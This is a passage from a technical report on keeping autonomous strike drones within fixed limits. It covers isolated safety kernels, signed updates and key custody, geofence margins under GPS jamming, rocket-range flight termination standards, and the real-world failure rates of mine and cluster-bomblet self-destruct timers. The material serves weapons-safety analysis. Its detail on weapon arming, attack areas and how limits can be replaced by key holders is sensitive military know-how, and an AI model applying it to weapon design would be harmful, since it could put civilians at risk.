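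Industrial use is at an earlier stage. Cofer (2025) reports in *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* that the aerospace company Collins ran its drone autonomy software, unmodified, in a virtual machine on seL4 and completed a simulated surveillance mission with several drones. Only part of the software ran on seL4, because it needed several processor cores and seL4's multicore support was unfinished.

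### A separate processor

Many small drones already have a companion computer beside the flight controller. If the safety kernel runs on the flight controller, or on a third board, an update to the companion computer cannot overwrite the kernel's memory or take its processor time. The companion computer can still send false messages, and if a new model makes it work harder, it may draw enough current to reset another board on the same power supply.

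Separate boards alone do not guarantee much. The original Little Bird already had a flight computer beside its mission computer, and the hackers still took control, presumably because the flight computer executed whatever commands it received. A monitor has to sit between the two, on hardware that the mission software does not control. *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, from TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, puts its monitor in a virtual machine on the mission computer and has it act on a separate flight controller. This saves a board, but the monitor again shares a processor with software it is supposed to check.

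The X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for experiments, offers the best evidence that fixed limits can stay in place while other software changes rapidly. Its "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits, disengage the experimental controller when the aircraft approaches one, and hand control to a human pilot. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that engineers proved the system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they installed machine-learning agents in 2022. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, engineers switched agents in minutes in December 2022 and could fly an updated agent within hours of the previous flight. Edwards Air Force Base reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. A strike drone could also use fixed limits, but it could not hand control to an onboard pilot.

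The Air Force has since built the same division into its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. A common standard separates flight autonomy, which keeps the aircraft safe, from mission autonomy, which controls how it carries out a task. In February 2026, Anduril's YFQ-44A switched from one company's mission software to another's in flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. The Air Force is also testing the standard on General Atomics' competing aircraft, as described in its *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*.

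Shield AI, whose Hivemind software flew first on that February flight, is developing a commercial runtime assurance layer. *Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025), by the company's engineering director, describes a set of monitors between Hivemind and the aircraft's flight control software that intervenes when a command would lead to a collision. Mark Skoog, who spent decades on automatic collision avoidance at NASA, leads the company's partner in the work.

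According to Shield AI, the layer first flew in June 2025 on a Cessna, where it ran on its own processor and only gave a pilot "Pull Up" alerts. In August it flew on a small remote-control aircraft with Hivemind on one board and ArduPilot on another. Hivemind planned routes into simulated terrain, and the layer intervened to prevent impact. In November, on a light aircraft, it also handled four kinds of encounter with other air traffic. In one further case, with traffic on the right and terrain in the way, the aircraft escaped by climbing to the left.

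Logan does not specify which board ran the monitors in the August test, so the degree of separation is unclear. The layer covers only dangers to flight, not the choice of target. The company planned to include it in its developer kit by mid-2026.

### A separate circuit for the warhead

The strongest separation comes from a circuit that keeps the warhead safe unless the kernel grants permission. The mission software has no connection for reprogramming the circuit, which can return to its safe state if a signal disappears. A faulty update can make the drone fly badly or miss, but it cannot grant that permission.

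The closest published examples act on motors. NASA's Safeguard unit, as Young and colleagues describe it, is independent of the autopilot and has two outputs. One warns the autopilot, which may not respond correctly. The other goes to a separate mechanism that can cut motor power or open a parachute. The system described in a patent, *System and apparatus for assured Limitation of flight operations*, goes further and disconnects the motors unless all of several checks return "SAFE". NASA has since flown small drones with a broader set of safety functions that run independently of the unassured autopilot (Ancel, 2024).

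The same logic would work for a warhead, except that the circuit's input remains exposed. If the circuit gets its position or "target confirmed" signal from the companion computer, false data from a faulty update can make it grant permission, however well engineers have isolated it.

### Signed updates and who holds the keys

Signatures control which new code can run on the drone, before partitions limit what that code can do. The manufacturer signs each version with a private key, and the drone checks the signature with the matching public key. In PX4's *Bootloader Secure Boot*, the public key is stored in the bootloader, the small program that runs first when the board powers up. The bootloader checks the firmware at every start. If someone has altered the code or signed it with the wrong key, the board does not start the flight stack and waits for a valid upload.

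The upload tool normally triggers the same check before it restarts the board. But when the firmware comes in several parts, the upload check covers only a signed table of contents. An update with a bad signature elsewhere can therefore upload without an error and leave the drone unable to start.

A signature shows who approved the code and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the code works. It also doesn't expire, so last year's version will still pass even if it has a fault that the maker has since fixed. The usual protection is a counter on the board that can only go up, so that the bootloader rejects any version with a lower number. PX4's guide describes no such counter. In wartime, a counter could block a unit that urgently needs to return to last week's software because this week's has failed. The maker can sign the old code again under a higher number, provided that someone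 with the key is reachable.

Settings stored outside the firmware, which may include limits, need their own check because a valid firmware signature alone does little to show whether someone has changed them. In *Firmware code checksum, parameter checksum, and RSA firmware signing support*, a request to ArduPilot's developers, a user explains that India's aviation regulator requires separate checksums for code and settings, as well as a signature with a certificate from an outside authority.

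Whoever holds the private key can replace the limits, so custody matters as much as cryptography. PX4's example comes with a published test key, which gives no protection if the manufacturer forgets to replace it. A manufacturer who loses its own key can no longer update its drones without connecting a hardware tool to each board. ArduPilot's *Creating Tamperproof Firmware* describes how a manufacturer can use its own keys, normally up to two, but the project also keeps a key that a selected senior developer can use to rescue a partner's drone in an emergency. On a weapon, each extra key gives its holder a way to replace the limits. A user in the forum thread *Understanding the expected behaviour after secure firmware* notes that the documentation describes three ArduPilot public keys beside the user's own.

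*Security in firmware update*, from the chip designer Arm, describes a way to divide the authority to sign updates. A permanent "trust anchor", installed at manufacture, can approve delegate keys that its owner may replace or revoke at any time. An army could give the drone's maker a delegate key for mission software only, and leave the key for the safety kernel with a procurement agency or a test authority. The maker could then send out a new recognition model every three weeks but could not change the limits. Using one key to sign everything is simpler, but the separation then depends on the maker's discipline.

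### One update, step by step

A hypothetical drone has three boards: a companion computer, a flight controller, and a small safety board that holds the kernel and has its own clock and satellite receiver. Engineers have built something similar to each part of this design.

1. The maker retrains the recognition model on new images and signs it with the mission-software key.
2. A technician copies it to the companion computer, whose bootloader checks the signature and version number.
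3. The new model and guidance code replace the old. The flight controller's firmware, the kernel's code, its keys and the braking distance measured for this airframe all stay.
4. Before launch, the crew loads the permitted area and search time onto the safety board, which checks that an authorised person signed them.
5. In flight, the companion computer sends commands in a fixed format. The kernel rejects any that are malformed, late or likely to break a limit, and the fallback controller takes over.

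Suppose the new model takes twice as long to process an image. Its commands arrive late, the fallback takes over, and the mission fails even though the weapon stayed within every limit. The maker should have caught this by testing the new version's timing, power draw and message format. Those tests are far shorter than a full trial of the weapon, and the kernel doesn't need to be retested.

Safeguard's operators load boundary coordinates before each flight, so the data that defines the limit changes every time even though the code stays fixed. Anyone who can sign a map file for a weapon that works this way can send it somewhere new without changing its software.

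### Limits that need the updated perception

Separation works better for some limits than for others.

| Limit | What the kernel must know | How well it separates from updates |
|---|---|---|
| Search time | Elapsed time | Cleanly, with its own clock |
| Altitude above launch | Air pressure | Well, with its own sensor |
| Permitted area, satellite signals available | Position | Well, with its own receiver, unless the enemy falsifies the signals |
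| Permitted area, satellite signals jammed | Position from motion or images | Poorly over long flights |
| Target class | What an object is | Poorly, because the check needs a recognition model |

A safety kernel cannot easily get a reliable position of its own when satellite signals are jammed. Young and colleagues argue that a monitor needs better positioning than the autopilot it watches, and for their tests they added a local network of ground transmitters. The indoor experiments of Chen and colleagues and de Niza and colleagues took the drone's position from cameras around the room. A drone over enemy territory cannot count on either, and may use image-matching software instead. That software is part of what gets updated, so the kernel would be taking its position from the code it is supposed to restrain.

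The kernel could instead track its own motion from measured acceleration, but a constant error $e$ in that measurement grows into a position error of $\tfrac{1}{2}et^2$. With $e = 0.01$ m/s², the position error is 18 m after one minute and 1.8 km after ten. A clock and a known top speed give a cruder limit that doesn't drift. A drone that cannot exceed 35 m/s over the ground is at most 21 km from its launch point after ten minutes. This limit would stop a faulty drone from reaching a distant city, but it would not protect a village 5 km away.

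Engineers can reduce the kernel's dependence on the updated mission software by letting that software veto an attack but never authorise one by itself. The kernel grants permission only if its own check and the mission software's check both pass. A bad update can then cause needless refusals, but it cannot permit an attack that the kernel's own check would reject.

The same rule cancels much of the benefit of updating when it is applied to target recognition. The kernel would need its own frozen recognition model, and the enemy's new camouflage would fool it. Suppose the frozen model still recognises 60 percent of newly camouflaged vehicles and the updated model recognises 90 percent. If both must agree, the weapon can attack at most 60 percent of these vehicles, so the army gains almost nothing from the update against the camouflage that prompted it. Commanders would soon want to update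 the kernel's model as well, and the whitelist would then change every few weeks along with the rest of the software.

Isolation cannot secure a safety property that depends on a recognition model. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that its method brings diminishing returns when a property depends on trusted components that are too many or too large, and a recognition model would be too large.

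## Geographic limits: geofences and automatic flight termination

A geofence avoids that difficulty because it requires only a position and a stored boundary. Hobbyists and small drone makers already get geofences free with open-source flight stacks. Rocket ranges enforce geographic limits with expensive equipment that destroys a vehicle before it can reach people.

### Inside or outside

The software stores the permitted area as a polygon, a list of corners joined by straight edges. To test a position, it takes an imaginary line running due east from that point and counts the edges the line crosses. An odd count means the point is inside. For an edge from $(x_1,y_1)$ to $(x_2,y_2)$, the line from $(x,y)$ crosses if exactly one end of the edge lies north of $y$ and

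$$x < x_1 + \frac{(y-y_1)(x_2-x_1)}{y_2-y_1}.$$

Suppose a geofence is 6 km wide and 4 km deep, with a V-shaped notch in its northern side that keeps drones away from a village. Its corners, in kilometres, are (0,0), (6,0), (6,4), (3,1) and (0,4). Software can count the edges directly east of a drone, and an odd count means the drone is inside. A drone at (1,2) has three edges to its east, so it is inside. A drone at (3,2) has two, so it is outside, in the notch. ArduPilot's *Inclusion and Exclusion Fences* gives a maximum of 70 corners per polygon, so the test checks at most 70 edges. Even a cheap flight controller can run it many times a second, and the code is short enough to verify properly.

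A safety margin requires the distance to the nearest edge as well. For a drone at $p$ and an edge from $a$ to $b$, that distance is

$$d = \min_{0 \le s \le 1} \lVert p - a - s(b-a) \rVert,$$

and the software takes the smallest value over all the edges. The drone at (1,2) is about 0.71 km from the notch.

An operator might also draw two permitted areas that overlap slightly, expecting the drone to fly from one into the other. According to ArduPilot's *GeoFencing*, leaving either area counts as a breach by default, even if the drone is still inside the other. A single setting changes the rule so that being inside any of the areas is enough. A firmware update that reset this setting would therefore change where the drone could fly without a breach, even though the stored corners of the areas stayed the same.

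### What happens at the line

PX4's ordinary geofence acts only after the drone has crossed it. To address this, the development version adds a second boundary inside the main one, according to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*. The drone might hold position at the inner boundary and end its flight only if it still crosses the outer one. The recommended gap is at least the stopping distance for a multicopter, or the circling radius for a fixed-wing drone, plus extra for wind and position error. But the inner boundary is off by default, and PX4 does not check that the gap is wide enough.

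A monitor prevents more violations when it acts early. In Tsai and Hariri's driving simulations, the predictive monitor halved restricted-zone violations, while one that checked only the car's current state left them almost unchanged, at 0.29 per run.

A geofence needs a wide margin to warn early enough to keep an aircraft inside. Slagel and colleagues proved that their fixed-wing aircraft stays inside its circle if the outer ring is as wide as the distance flown between checks plus two turning radii. At 25 m/s, with a turning radius of 110 m and checks every half second, that width is about 233 m. The inner circle also needs a radius of at least about 440 m so that the aircraft can finish its turn facing the centre. The proof therefore applies only to areas more than 1.3 km across.

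The action a drone takes after breaching a fence can also cause problems. A fixed-wing drone running ArduPilot can be set to fly to a return point, which by default is the geometric centre of the fence. In the notched area above, the centre lies inside the notch, so the drone would fly to the village. An operator who notices this before launch can prevent it by setting a separate rally point.

These tools are awkward to use on one-way weapons. PX4's *Geofence* explains that the flight controller rejects any fence that does not contain the home position, which is normally the launch site. A strike drone's flight area must therefore include its own side's positions and everything on the way to the front. The drone needs a separate, smaller attack area so that it does not strike those places.

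### How wrong the position can be

The monitor compares an estimated position with the boundary, so the margin $m$ has to cover every way in which the two can differ:

$$m \ge e_{\text{position}} + e_{\text{map}} + d_{\text{stop}}.$$

With good satellite reception, the position error is around 5 m. The multicopter in the earlier example needs 75 m to react and brake, so the margin is 80 m, ignoring map error. In a permitted area 2 km square, the drone can then use 85 percent of the space.

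Suppose jamming blocks satellite navigation, and the drone's position estimate drifts by 2 percent of the distance travelled. After 10 km, the error is 200 m, the margin is 275 m, and the usable share of the square falls to 53 percent. After 30 km, the usable share is 11 percent. After about 46 km, the monitor could not confirm at any point in the square that the drone was inside and able to stop in time.

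Those figures are based on a worst-case drift of 2 percent, but published drift figures are usually averages. If 200 m is one standard deviation of a normally distributed error, the drone will be more than 200 m closer to a given boundary than its estimated position in about one flight in six. Allowing for three standard deviations reduces the chance of exceeding the allowance to about one in 740, but the margin grows to 675 m after only 10 km, which again leaves the drone with 11 percent of its area.

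How quickly the error grows depends on what replaces the satellites. The table compares methods for a drone that flies 10 km at 25 m/s, which takes 400 seconds. The figures are calculated or typical values, not combat results.

| Method | Error after 10 km | How the error grows |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap motion sensors alone, with a constant error of 0.01 m/s² | 800 m | With the square of time |
| Airspeed and compass, with the wind misjudged by 2 m/s | 800 m | With time |
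| Inertial unit of airliner quality, drifting about one nautical mile an hour | 200 m | Roughly with time |
| Visual odometry, which tracks how the ground moves through the camera image | 50–200 m | With distance |
| Matching the camera image to a stored map | A few metres to a few tens of metres | Hardly at all, while matches succeed |

The airliner-quality unit costs far more than a cheap strike drone, and visual odometry is about as accurate with a camera and a small computer. Only image matching keeps the error small on a long flight. It can fail in smoke or darkness, over snow or featureless fields, and over ground that shelling has changed since the reference pictures were taken. A false match is more dangerous than steady drift because it can produce a position estimate that is in the wrong field but has high confidence.

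A safety kernel can make limited use of image matching without relying on it. The kernel keeps its own rough position estimate from motion sensors, with a circle around it showing the possible error, and rejects any image fix outside the circle. The circle must keep growing even when the fixes look good, because if each accepted fix shrank it, a faulty software update could shift the estimate little by little until it was kilometres off. The kernel would still have to base its margin on the full circle, so this method catches gross errors but recovers little of the space lost to the margin.

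Current open-source software handles a lost position in ways that suit peacetime flying. In ArduPilot, the fence switches off if a multicopter loses satellite lock and its position estimate fails. A drone in an autonomous mode then lands, so that it cannot travel far outside the fence. Along a jammed front line, every drone set up this way would come down with its warhead soon after it met the jamming.

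Fixed-wing drones running PX4 have the opposite problem. As long as an airspeed sensor works, the software never strictly declares the position invalid, so the geofence stays active even if the wind estimate has put it 800 m out of place. Operators can set an accuracy threshold that triggers a response, but outside mission and hold modes the response is only a warning.

### Turning back, staying unarmed or ending the flight

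A navigation fence keeps the whole aircraft out of an area. This protects people there from a crash as well as an attack, but the aircraft needs a reliable position estimate throughout the flight and enough room to turn. A false alarm ends the mission, and false alarms would be common under jamming.

An attack fence lets the drone fly anywhere in the wider flight area but keeps the fuze unarmed outside the attack area. The fence therefore depends on the target's position rather than the drone's braking distance. If the drone begins its attack run 400 m from a vehicle, the run takes 16 seconds. A vehicle moving at 15 m/s covers 240 m in that time and could leave the attack area with the drone behind it. The drone estimates the vehicle's position using its camera software, which the kernel should not rely on.

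The kernel can avoid relying on it by limiting how long the fuze stays armed. If the drone's top speed is $v_{\max}$, the fuze returns to safe after $T$ seconds, and the position error is at most $e$, then the warhead cannot go off outside the area as long as the drone arms at least

$$e + v_{\max}T$$

inside the boundary. With a top speed of 35 m/s, 10 seconds and an error of 200 m, that is 550 m, which leaves 20 percent of the 2 km square for arming. With a 5 m error it leaves about 42 percent. This takes a lot of space, but the guarantee does not depend on any recognition software. It does depend on a fuze that can return to safe, which many cheap drones lack.

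Open-source software also offers flight termination as a last resort. The function in ArduPilot's *Advanced Failsafe Configuration* was written for the Outback Challenge, an Australian drone competition whose rules put containment above saving the aircraft. When a fixed-wing drone breaches the fence, the software cuts the throttle and turns every control surface to its limit, so the aircraft spins into the ground. A second processor does the same if the main one stops communicating. Nothing can reverse the termination. The function works only if the operator enables it and sets the termination action to 42 (or 43, which makes some hybrid aircraft land instead). With any other value, the software reports that the flight should end, but the drone keeps flying.

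One of its options terminates the flight if the drone loses both satellite lock and contact with its ground station. That combination would suggest a serious fault in Australia, but jamming often causes both losses at once in Ukraine, where the setting would bring down a large share of working drones.

Withdrawing permission to attack is therefore the least disruptive response when a drone's position is uncertain. The drone loses one opportunity to attack, but it can continue towards a place where its position can be reliably determined again. Terminating the flight makes more sense when the drone could reach a protected area despite the other safeguards, provided that its operators have already decided where the wreck may fall.

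### How rocket ranges end a flight

For decades, American rocket ranges depended on a safety officer who watched a display, fed by radar and telemetry, of where the rocket was and where its debris would land. If the predicted landing point moved towards a protected area, the officer sent a coded radio command that fired explosive charges or shut off the engines. This method needs ground stations with a clear radio path to the rocket, and some flights need several temporary stations. The officer's reaction time also delays the command.

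An autonomous flight termination system moves the decision to end a flight from the ground to the vehicle. Before launch, engineers load it with mission rules such as boundary lines and limits on the trajectory. The system tracks the vehicle and triggers termination if it breaks a rule. It works like a drone's geofence, but it applies the boundary to the predicted impact point instead of the current position.

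Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a vehicle at height $h$ with horizontal speed $v_x$ and upward speed $v_z$ will land this far ahead if its thrust stops now:

$$x = v_x \cdot \frac{v_z + \sqrt{v_z^2 + 2gh}}{g}.$$

A rocket 20 km up, moving at 500 m/s horizontally and 600 m/s upwards, would land about 75 km downrange if its engines stopped. If they add 20 m/s of horizontal speed in the next second, the impact point moves 3 km further, so delays of a second or two are serious.

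The same formula applies to a drone. One flying level at 100 m and 25 m/s lands about 113 m ahead if its motors stop, so the kernel must act before the drone reaches the boundary. A fixed-wing drone that glides 10 m for every metre of height would travel 1 km from the same height, which is why ArduPilot forces a spin. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which American test ranges share, likewise requires that a terminated vehicle be unable to glide out of its danger area.

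### What 0.999 means

The standard requires a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 at 95 percent confidence. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) set the same figure for commercial launches. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the Federal Aviation Administration now also allows a less reliable class of system, depending on how many casualties a failure could cause.

The 0.999 reliability figure is a prediction. Demonstrating it by testing alone would take about 3,000 successful terminations in a row, which is impractical because each one would destroy a rocket. The Range Commanders Council instead treats the requirement as met if the system follows the standard's design rules and passes its component and system tests.

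Several of those rules would also suit a safety kernel:

- No single failure may disable the system, and each of its redundant halves has its own power source.
- A failure elsewhere in the vehicle must not stop it from working.
- An autonomous unit needs at least two independent sources of position, and neither may drop out for more than three seconds.
- If it shares an inertial unit with the vehicle's guidance, engineers must arrange to check that unit against another source after every critical event in flight.
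- Once a termination begins, nothing can cancel it. Most ranges accept a delay of up to 250 milliseconds between the command and the action.

Redundancy makes such a high figure possible. If two independent units each fail 3 percent of the time, both fail in only 0.09 percent of cases, for a reliability of 0.9991. But if a tenth of each unit's failures come from a fault that both share, such as a bug in the same software, both fail in about 0.37 percent of cases and the system misses the requirement. The standard therefore requires that no credible software fault can disable both units. Two identical cheap boards on a drone would give much less protection than their separate failure rates suggest.

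### The record so far

SpaceX first relied on an autonomous system for a Falcon 9 launch from Florida in February 2017. None of the more than 500 Falcon launches since then has ended in a mistaken termination, so by the $3/n$ rule, the rate of false terminations is probably below 0.6 percent per flight. These flights provide much less evidence about whether the system would work when needed, because Falcon rockets have hardly ever strayed.

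On Starship's first full test flight, in April 2023, the rocket lost altitude and began to tumble, and the autonomous flight termination system fired its charges. The charges did not break the vehicle up at once, and it kept tumbling for about 40 seconds. SpaceX reported that every detonator had fired as expected, so the electronics had worked, but the charges had not damaged the structure enough to destroy it quickly. Tests of individual components would not have shown this. SpaceX strengthened the system, and on the second flight, in November 2023, the system ended the upper stage's flight after detecting that a mission rule had been broken.

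A monitor can also destroy a healthy vehicle. Rocket Lab's first Electron, launched from New Zealand in May 2017, was flying normally when safety officials ended the flight. They had lost the rocket's position data because a contractor had set up ground equipment incorrectly. That flight used the older method, in which people decide whether to end the flight, but an autonomous unit must also either end the flight or let it continue whenever it loses position data.

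### From a rocket range to a battlefield

Range officials clear people from the places where debris may fall, so a terminated rocket usually comes down on empty land or sea. The Range Commanders Council allows a remotely piloted aircraft to crash when it loses its control link, provided it comes down within the cleared area. A battlefield has no cleared area, and the attack zone itself may contain civilians who could not leave.

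The comparison with rocket ranges is weakest on positioning. Ranges operate under open skies in friendly territory, and their rules permit a positioning dropout of at most three seconds. A jammed drone may fly for 400 seconds or more without a satellite fix. If it followed the range rule strictly, it would have to terminate its flight almost as soon as the jamming began, and an enemy could bring down waves of drones with a radio transmitter.

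The same failure rate produces more failures when there are more flights. American companies and agencies launch a few hundred rockets a year at most. If an army launched a million autonomous drones a year and 1 percent of them headed out of their area, a termination system with 0.999 reliability would fail on about 10 of those 10,000 drones. A single unit that works 97 percent of the time would fail on about 300.

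Drone makers could hardly reach the higher figure at an acceptable price. The range standard requires sample components to go through vibration and shock tests and at least 24 temperature cycles spanning at least −34°C to 71°C. It also requires independent engineers to check the software. A rocket programme can absorb these costs, but the maker of a drone worth a few hundred dollars could do so only by spreading them over a very large number of identical units.

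Still, drones have some advantages over rockets. A drone is slower, its impact point is only about a hundred metres ahead, and it travels only 6 m during a quarter-second delay. A range cannot make a rocket's fuel harmless in flight, but a drone's kernel can keep the warhead unarmed. The part of the rocket model that transfers best to drones is therefore the independent unit with its own power and sensors, and rules loaded before launch, while destroying the vehicle whenever its position becomes uncertain transfers worst.

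### Which updates leave the boundary intact

Once a rocket range has approved a termination unit, any change to the unit's software needs the same validation as the original, plus the range's consent, before production continues. Only the mission data changes from flight to flight, as in the three-board drone described earlier.

In that design, updates to the recognition, route-planning and guidance code do not affect the geofence. Updates to the radio software do not affect it either, unless the kernel uses loss of the link as a trigger. Retuning the flight controller can widen the drone's turn, so engineers have to measure the turn again afterward.

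Updates to navigation software are the main danger, particularly when satellite positioning is unavailable. A new image-matching model that is more accurate on average may still fail badly over one kind of terrain. The reference images matter as much as the code, because if someone aligns a new set 150 m too far east, every fence that relies on it shifts by the same distance. Until the manufacturer has measured the position error in new flights after updating either the code or the images, it should treat that error as unknown, and the kernel should keep using the older, larger margin.

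The boundary file can contain errors even when all the software works correctly. In January 2018, an Ariane 5 flew about 20 degrees off its planned course from the moment it left the pad in French Guiana. The rocket worked properly, but engineers had given its inertial units the wrong heading for that mission. A signature check would not have caught the mistake. For a weapon, a second person could plot the boundary corners loaded into the weapon on a separate map before launch and compare them with the commander's order.

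## Time limits and self-destruction, from mines and cluster munitions to searching drones

A clock is much easier to protect than a position estimate. A cheap quartz timer drifts by perhaps 0.03 seconds in ten minutes, and jamming does not affect it. International law has required timers on some munitions since the 1990s, and they have performed considerably worse in the field than in trials.

### What the mine rules require

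*Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, contains the rules for mines. It is part of a UN convention on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The protocol defines three ways a munition can automatically stop being a threat. Self-destruction destroys the munition. Self-neutralization makes it inoperable, for example by disabling its firing mechanism. Self-deactivation occurs when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out for good.

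The strictest numerical limits apply to anti-personnel mines that artillery, rockets or aircraft scatter from a distance. Makers must design and build these mines so that no more than 10 percent of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up self-deactivation feature, and the two features together must leave no more than one mine in a thousand working after 120 days.

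Of 1,000 activated mines, then, up to 100 may remain on day 30 and one on day 120. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the back-up may fail in at most

$$\frac{0.001}{0.10} = 1\%$$

of the mines that the self-destruct misses. All 1,000 may stay live for the first month, which makes 30,000 mine-days of danger. The 100 survivors can add at most 9,000 more by day 120. Even with perfect compliance, most of the danger comes before any deadline has passed.

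The protocol has several gaps. The percentages cover only activated mines, so a mine that never armed does not count as a failure, even though it still contains explosive. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines have to meet the percentages only outside areas that soldiers mark, fence and monitor. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need these mechanisms only "to the extent feasible", with no required percentage. States could postpone the requirements for older mines for up to nine years after the protocol entered into force, a provision that Belarus invoked in 2004, according to the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank. The percentages are also a design standard, and the protocol prescribes no test for checking them.

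### Five conditions for cluster munitions

Cluster munitions scatter small explosives, called bomblets or submunitions, over a wide area. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans them but leaves out a weapon that meets all five of these conditions, in the text published by the United Nations:

1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than 4 kg.
3. Each can detect and engage a single target object.
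4. Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
5. Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The exception fits sensor-fuzed weapons, which release a few submunitions that each scan for a vehicle as they descend. The exception sets no maximum failure rate, though some states had wanted one during the negotiations, or had wanted to exempt any bomblet with a self-destruct mechanism. They had in mind the Israeli M85, widely regarded as the most reliable bomblet available.

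### The M85 in Lebanon

An M85 bomblet weighs 292 grams, and one artillery shell carries 49 of them. Each has an impact fuze and a slow-burning delay that lights as the bomblet arms in the air. The delay should set off the bomblet 15 seconds later if the impact does not.

Manufacturers and armies claimed bomblet failure rates below 1 percent. British commanders in Iraq in 2003 assumed a rate of 0.74 percent. In a 2006 Norwegian trial, 104 of the 9,408 bomblets dropped on hard gravel were duds, a rate of 1.11 percent.

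Israel fired M85s into southern Lebanon that same summer. *M85*, a study for the aid organisation Norwegian People's Aid (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007), confirmed 19 sites where the bomblets had landed and examined six closely. A clearance team searched four of the six on and below the surface. Israel had not released its firing data, so the researchers worked out the number of shells from the empty casings and tail parts on the ground, then multiplied by 49, the number of bomblets in each shell. Three sites gave firm results.

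| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | At most 4 | 196 | 19 | At least 9.6% |
| CBU 805 | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

Together that is 42 duds from 392 bomblets, or 10.7 percent. At the claimed rate there would have been about four.

Eight shells are a small sample, and one shell gives only a rough estimate of the dud rate. Six duds out of 49 is compatible with a rate of anywhere from about 5 to 25 percent. The sample is also biased towards high rates because, as King and colleagues acknowledge, clearance teams heard about a site only if someone had found duds there. If the true rate were 1 percent, 61 percent of shells would leave no duds and would be missing from the sample. The rest would average about 1.3 duds each, an apparent rate of 2.6 percent. The selection could therefore more than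 double a low rate, but it could hardly raise a rate of 1 percent to 10 percent.

Other choices lowered the figure. The researchers assumed four shells at CBU 804 although three was more likely, and they left out shells that had failed to open properly. At CBU 601 Alpha, three such shells left another 43 duds. Another clearance group's quick check at a different site gave a lower rough estimate of 1.5 to 3 percent, but that group expected a proper search to find more. The study did not aim to produce an average for the whole war and cannot support one, but its results contradict the claim of "less than 1 percent".

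### Why the back-up failed too

The self-destruct depended on the mechanism it was meant to back up. A bomblet could fail to arm because its ribbon tore or its fuze was bent as the bomblet left the shell, and then neither the impact fuze nor the self-destruct delay could work. Both also fired the same detonator, so a faulty detonator disabled both.

The Norwegian trial could not have revealed this because the impact fuze nearly always worked on hard gravel, and only 35 bomblets tested the self-destruct device. It worked in 26 of them. Without it, the failure rate would have been 1.38 percent instead of 1.11 percent, so the device contributed very little to the low failure rate that its supporters credited to it.

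In Lebanon, about half of the duds from normally opened shells had armed fully, so both mechanisms had failed. If that share held at the three measured sites, both mechanisms failed in around 5 percent of all bomblets after arming, compared with 0.1 percent in Norway. The study names faulty explosive parts as the suspected cause and quotes a US Army fuze specialist's warning that age and rough conditions degrade burning delays. The Lebanese duds dated from 1990.

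A dud that never armed can also be dangerous. Laboratory tests showed that rough handling could complete the arming of an M85 and set it off. In April 2007, a buried M85 killed a woman working in her garden in the village of Aynata.

The main lesson for drones is that a self-destruct timer needs its own power and its own way of firing, much like the redundant halves of a rocket's termination system. A timer that uses the main battery, the main fuze and the only detonator will tend to fail when they do. Engineers also have to test the timer on drones whose main fuze has already failed, because otherwise the trial measures the reliability of the main fuze.

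### Newer munitions and weaker treaties

Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025, and at least 47 countries condemned the decision, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Its defence minister had assured parliament that modern cluster munitions are safer and that their effects can be controlled, as Militarnyi's *Lithuania Withdraws from Cluster Munitions Ban, Citing Security Concerns* reports. Norwegian People's Aid responded by republishing the M85 study with a *Notice of Re-Release* (2025). It accepts that new self-destruct designs have appeared, notably in Russia, but denies that any of them changes the study's conclusions. It adds that a 1 percent failure rate for every cluster munition fired into Lebanon would still have left roughly 40,000 duds. Norwegian People's Aid campaigns for the ban, so it is not a neutral judge, but the minister gave no combat data to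 support the assurance.

American mines show a similar gap between claimed and actual reliability. In 2020 Pentagon officials said an anti-personnel mine had a 6 in a million chance of outlasting its set period, according to The Washington Times (2020). FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group, cites a finding by the US Government Accountability Office that "smart mines" in the 1991 Gulf War failed at 150 times the rate the Pentagon had claimed. The actual failure rate depends on what that claimed rate was. It would be 1.5 percent if the claim was one in 10,000, but under 0.1 percent if it was 6 in a million. The mines' age adds to the uncertainty. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, notes that the US last produced them in 1997 and that their failure rates are now often unknown.

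The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines whether or not they self-destruct, but Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left it. Poland's exit took effect in February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports that Ukraine declared its membership suspended, which the other members rejected because the treaty does not allow suspension. The 30-day and 120-day limits become much more important for a country that leaves the Ottawa treaty but stays in Amended Protocol II. Mines and explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes part of that toll to new use and production, though the total does not show how many of the mines had timers.

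In December 2025 the US Department of War (2025) issued an interim policy that removes the geographic limits on using mines but keeps the time limits. Every activated landmine, whether scattered or laid by hand, must self-destruct within 30 days and have a back-up that deactivates it. This requirement is stricter than the protocol's. Safety now depends more on the timer, because the same mine may be used anywhere a senior commander approves. *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, 2026) reports trials of an autonomous version of the Volcano dispenser, which spreads up to 960 mines over 32 acres. If a tenth of a full load failed to self-destruct, 96 mines would remain.

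### Three clocks on one drone

On a drone, "time limit" can mean three things. A flight limit caps how long the drone can stay in the air, and the battery imposes one even if nobody sets one. A search limit caps how long the drone may pick and attack targets by itself, after which it can still fly, but unarmed. A live limit caps how long the warhead can still fire after the drone has come down.

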